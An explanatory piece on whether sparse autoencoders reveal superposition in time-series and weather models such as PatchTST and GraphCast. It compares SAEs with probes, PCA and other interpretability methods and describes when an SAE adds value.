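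Yıldırım trained small, single-layer versions of PatchTST and found that they forecast about as well as the published three-layer model on most datasets. The SAEs took their input from the widest part of that layer, which has 32 to 256 values, and had dictionaries half, one and four times that size. When the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the activations, the effect on forecast error differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average between the smallest and largest dictionaries. If the layer were using superposition, a larger dictionary should have recovered more of its concepts and preserved the forecasts better.

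Yıldırım also made the ten most active features five times as strong. The forecasts changed by 0.03 standard deviations of the data on average, and by 0.06 at most.

Another explanation for both results is that the forecasts barely depend on the details of this layer. In one of the traffic tests, the half-size SAE had an average of 0.3 active features per input, so at least 70% of inputs had none and got the same fixed reconstruction. The forecast error still rose by only 3%. A separate check found that the layer does affect the forecasts, but a better dictionary can improve them only slightly when such a crude copy already works nearly as well as the original.

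The paper's abstract also describes large parts of the bigger dictionaries as inactive. This was true in only three of the 32 tests, all on traffic data. In the other 29, at most 7% of features were inactive.

Yıldırım acknowledges that other training methods, sparsity penalties or decompositions might find more structure, and that the study didn't examine other parts of the model. A model can forecast these series well without strong superposition, but other forecasting models may still use it. Two studies of larger, pretrained time-series models did find interpretable features.

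Superposition is more likely in GraphCast, because each node must summarise nearly 12,000 numbers (474 inputs at each of about 25 grid points) in a vector of 512. Neighbouring points are so alike that the number of independent quantities is much smaller than 12,000, and nobody knows whether it exceeds 512.

### When an SAE adds something

| Method | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
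| Linear probe | Labels for one concept | Whether a layer contains the concept |
| Difference of averages | Two contrasting sets of examples | What happens when activations move from one set towards the other |
| Intermediate decoding | The model's decoder and a sample of activations | The forecast at each layer |
| Principal components | A sample of activations | The directions that vary most |
| Relevance propagation | The model's weights and one input | Which parts of the input mattered |
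| SAE | A very large sample of activations, and people to name the features | Recurring patterns that nobody specified |

As Peng and colleagues argue, an SAE is most useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label. MacMillan and Ouellette, for example, had little reason to train a sea-ice probe on a model that receives no data on ice extent. Once a feature had suggested that the model represented sea ice, satellite records could supply the labels for a probe, which would be the better way to test the idea.

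An SAE also helps when a model probably has many unknown concepts, some of them rare. PCA can find at most 512 components in GraphCast's vectors, and the leading ones will mostly describe common variation such as the seasons. But other unsupervised methods can also produce long lists of candidate concepts. Marks agrees that SAEs are closer to clustering than to a way of finding a model's true concepts, so a study that uses an SAE to generate ideas should compare it with clustering.

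Sometimes labels exist but can't separate two things that always occur together, such as collapsed lungs and chest drains in one classifier's training X-rays. An SAE trained on a wider collection, in which the two sometimes occur apart, might learn a feature for each. A radiologist could then remove the drain feature from the classifier without labelling more images. Marks thinks interpretability is more promising for this kind of problem than for finding unknown concepts. But in Marks's example, where the goal was to remove gender from a classifier of people's occupations, deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

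An SAE allows local edits, because scaling a feature changes only the nodes where it is active. But ordinary bias correction did about as well at correcting storm pressure forecasts. A researcher could also make a local edit by adding a difference of averages only inside the storm. Comparing that method with an SAE on Hurricane Ida, using edits of the same size and the same checks on wind and pressure, would show whether local editing requires an SAE.
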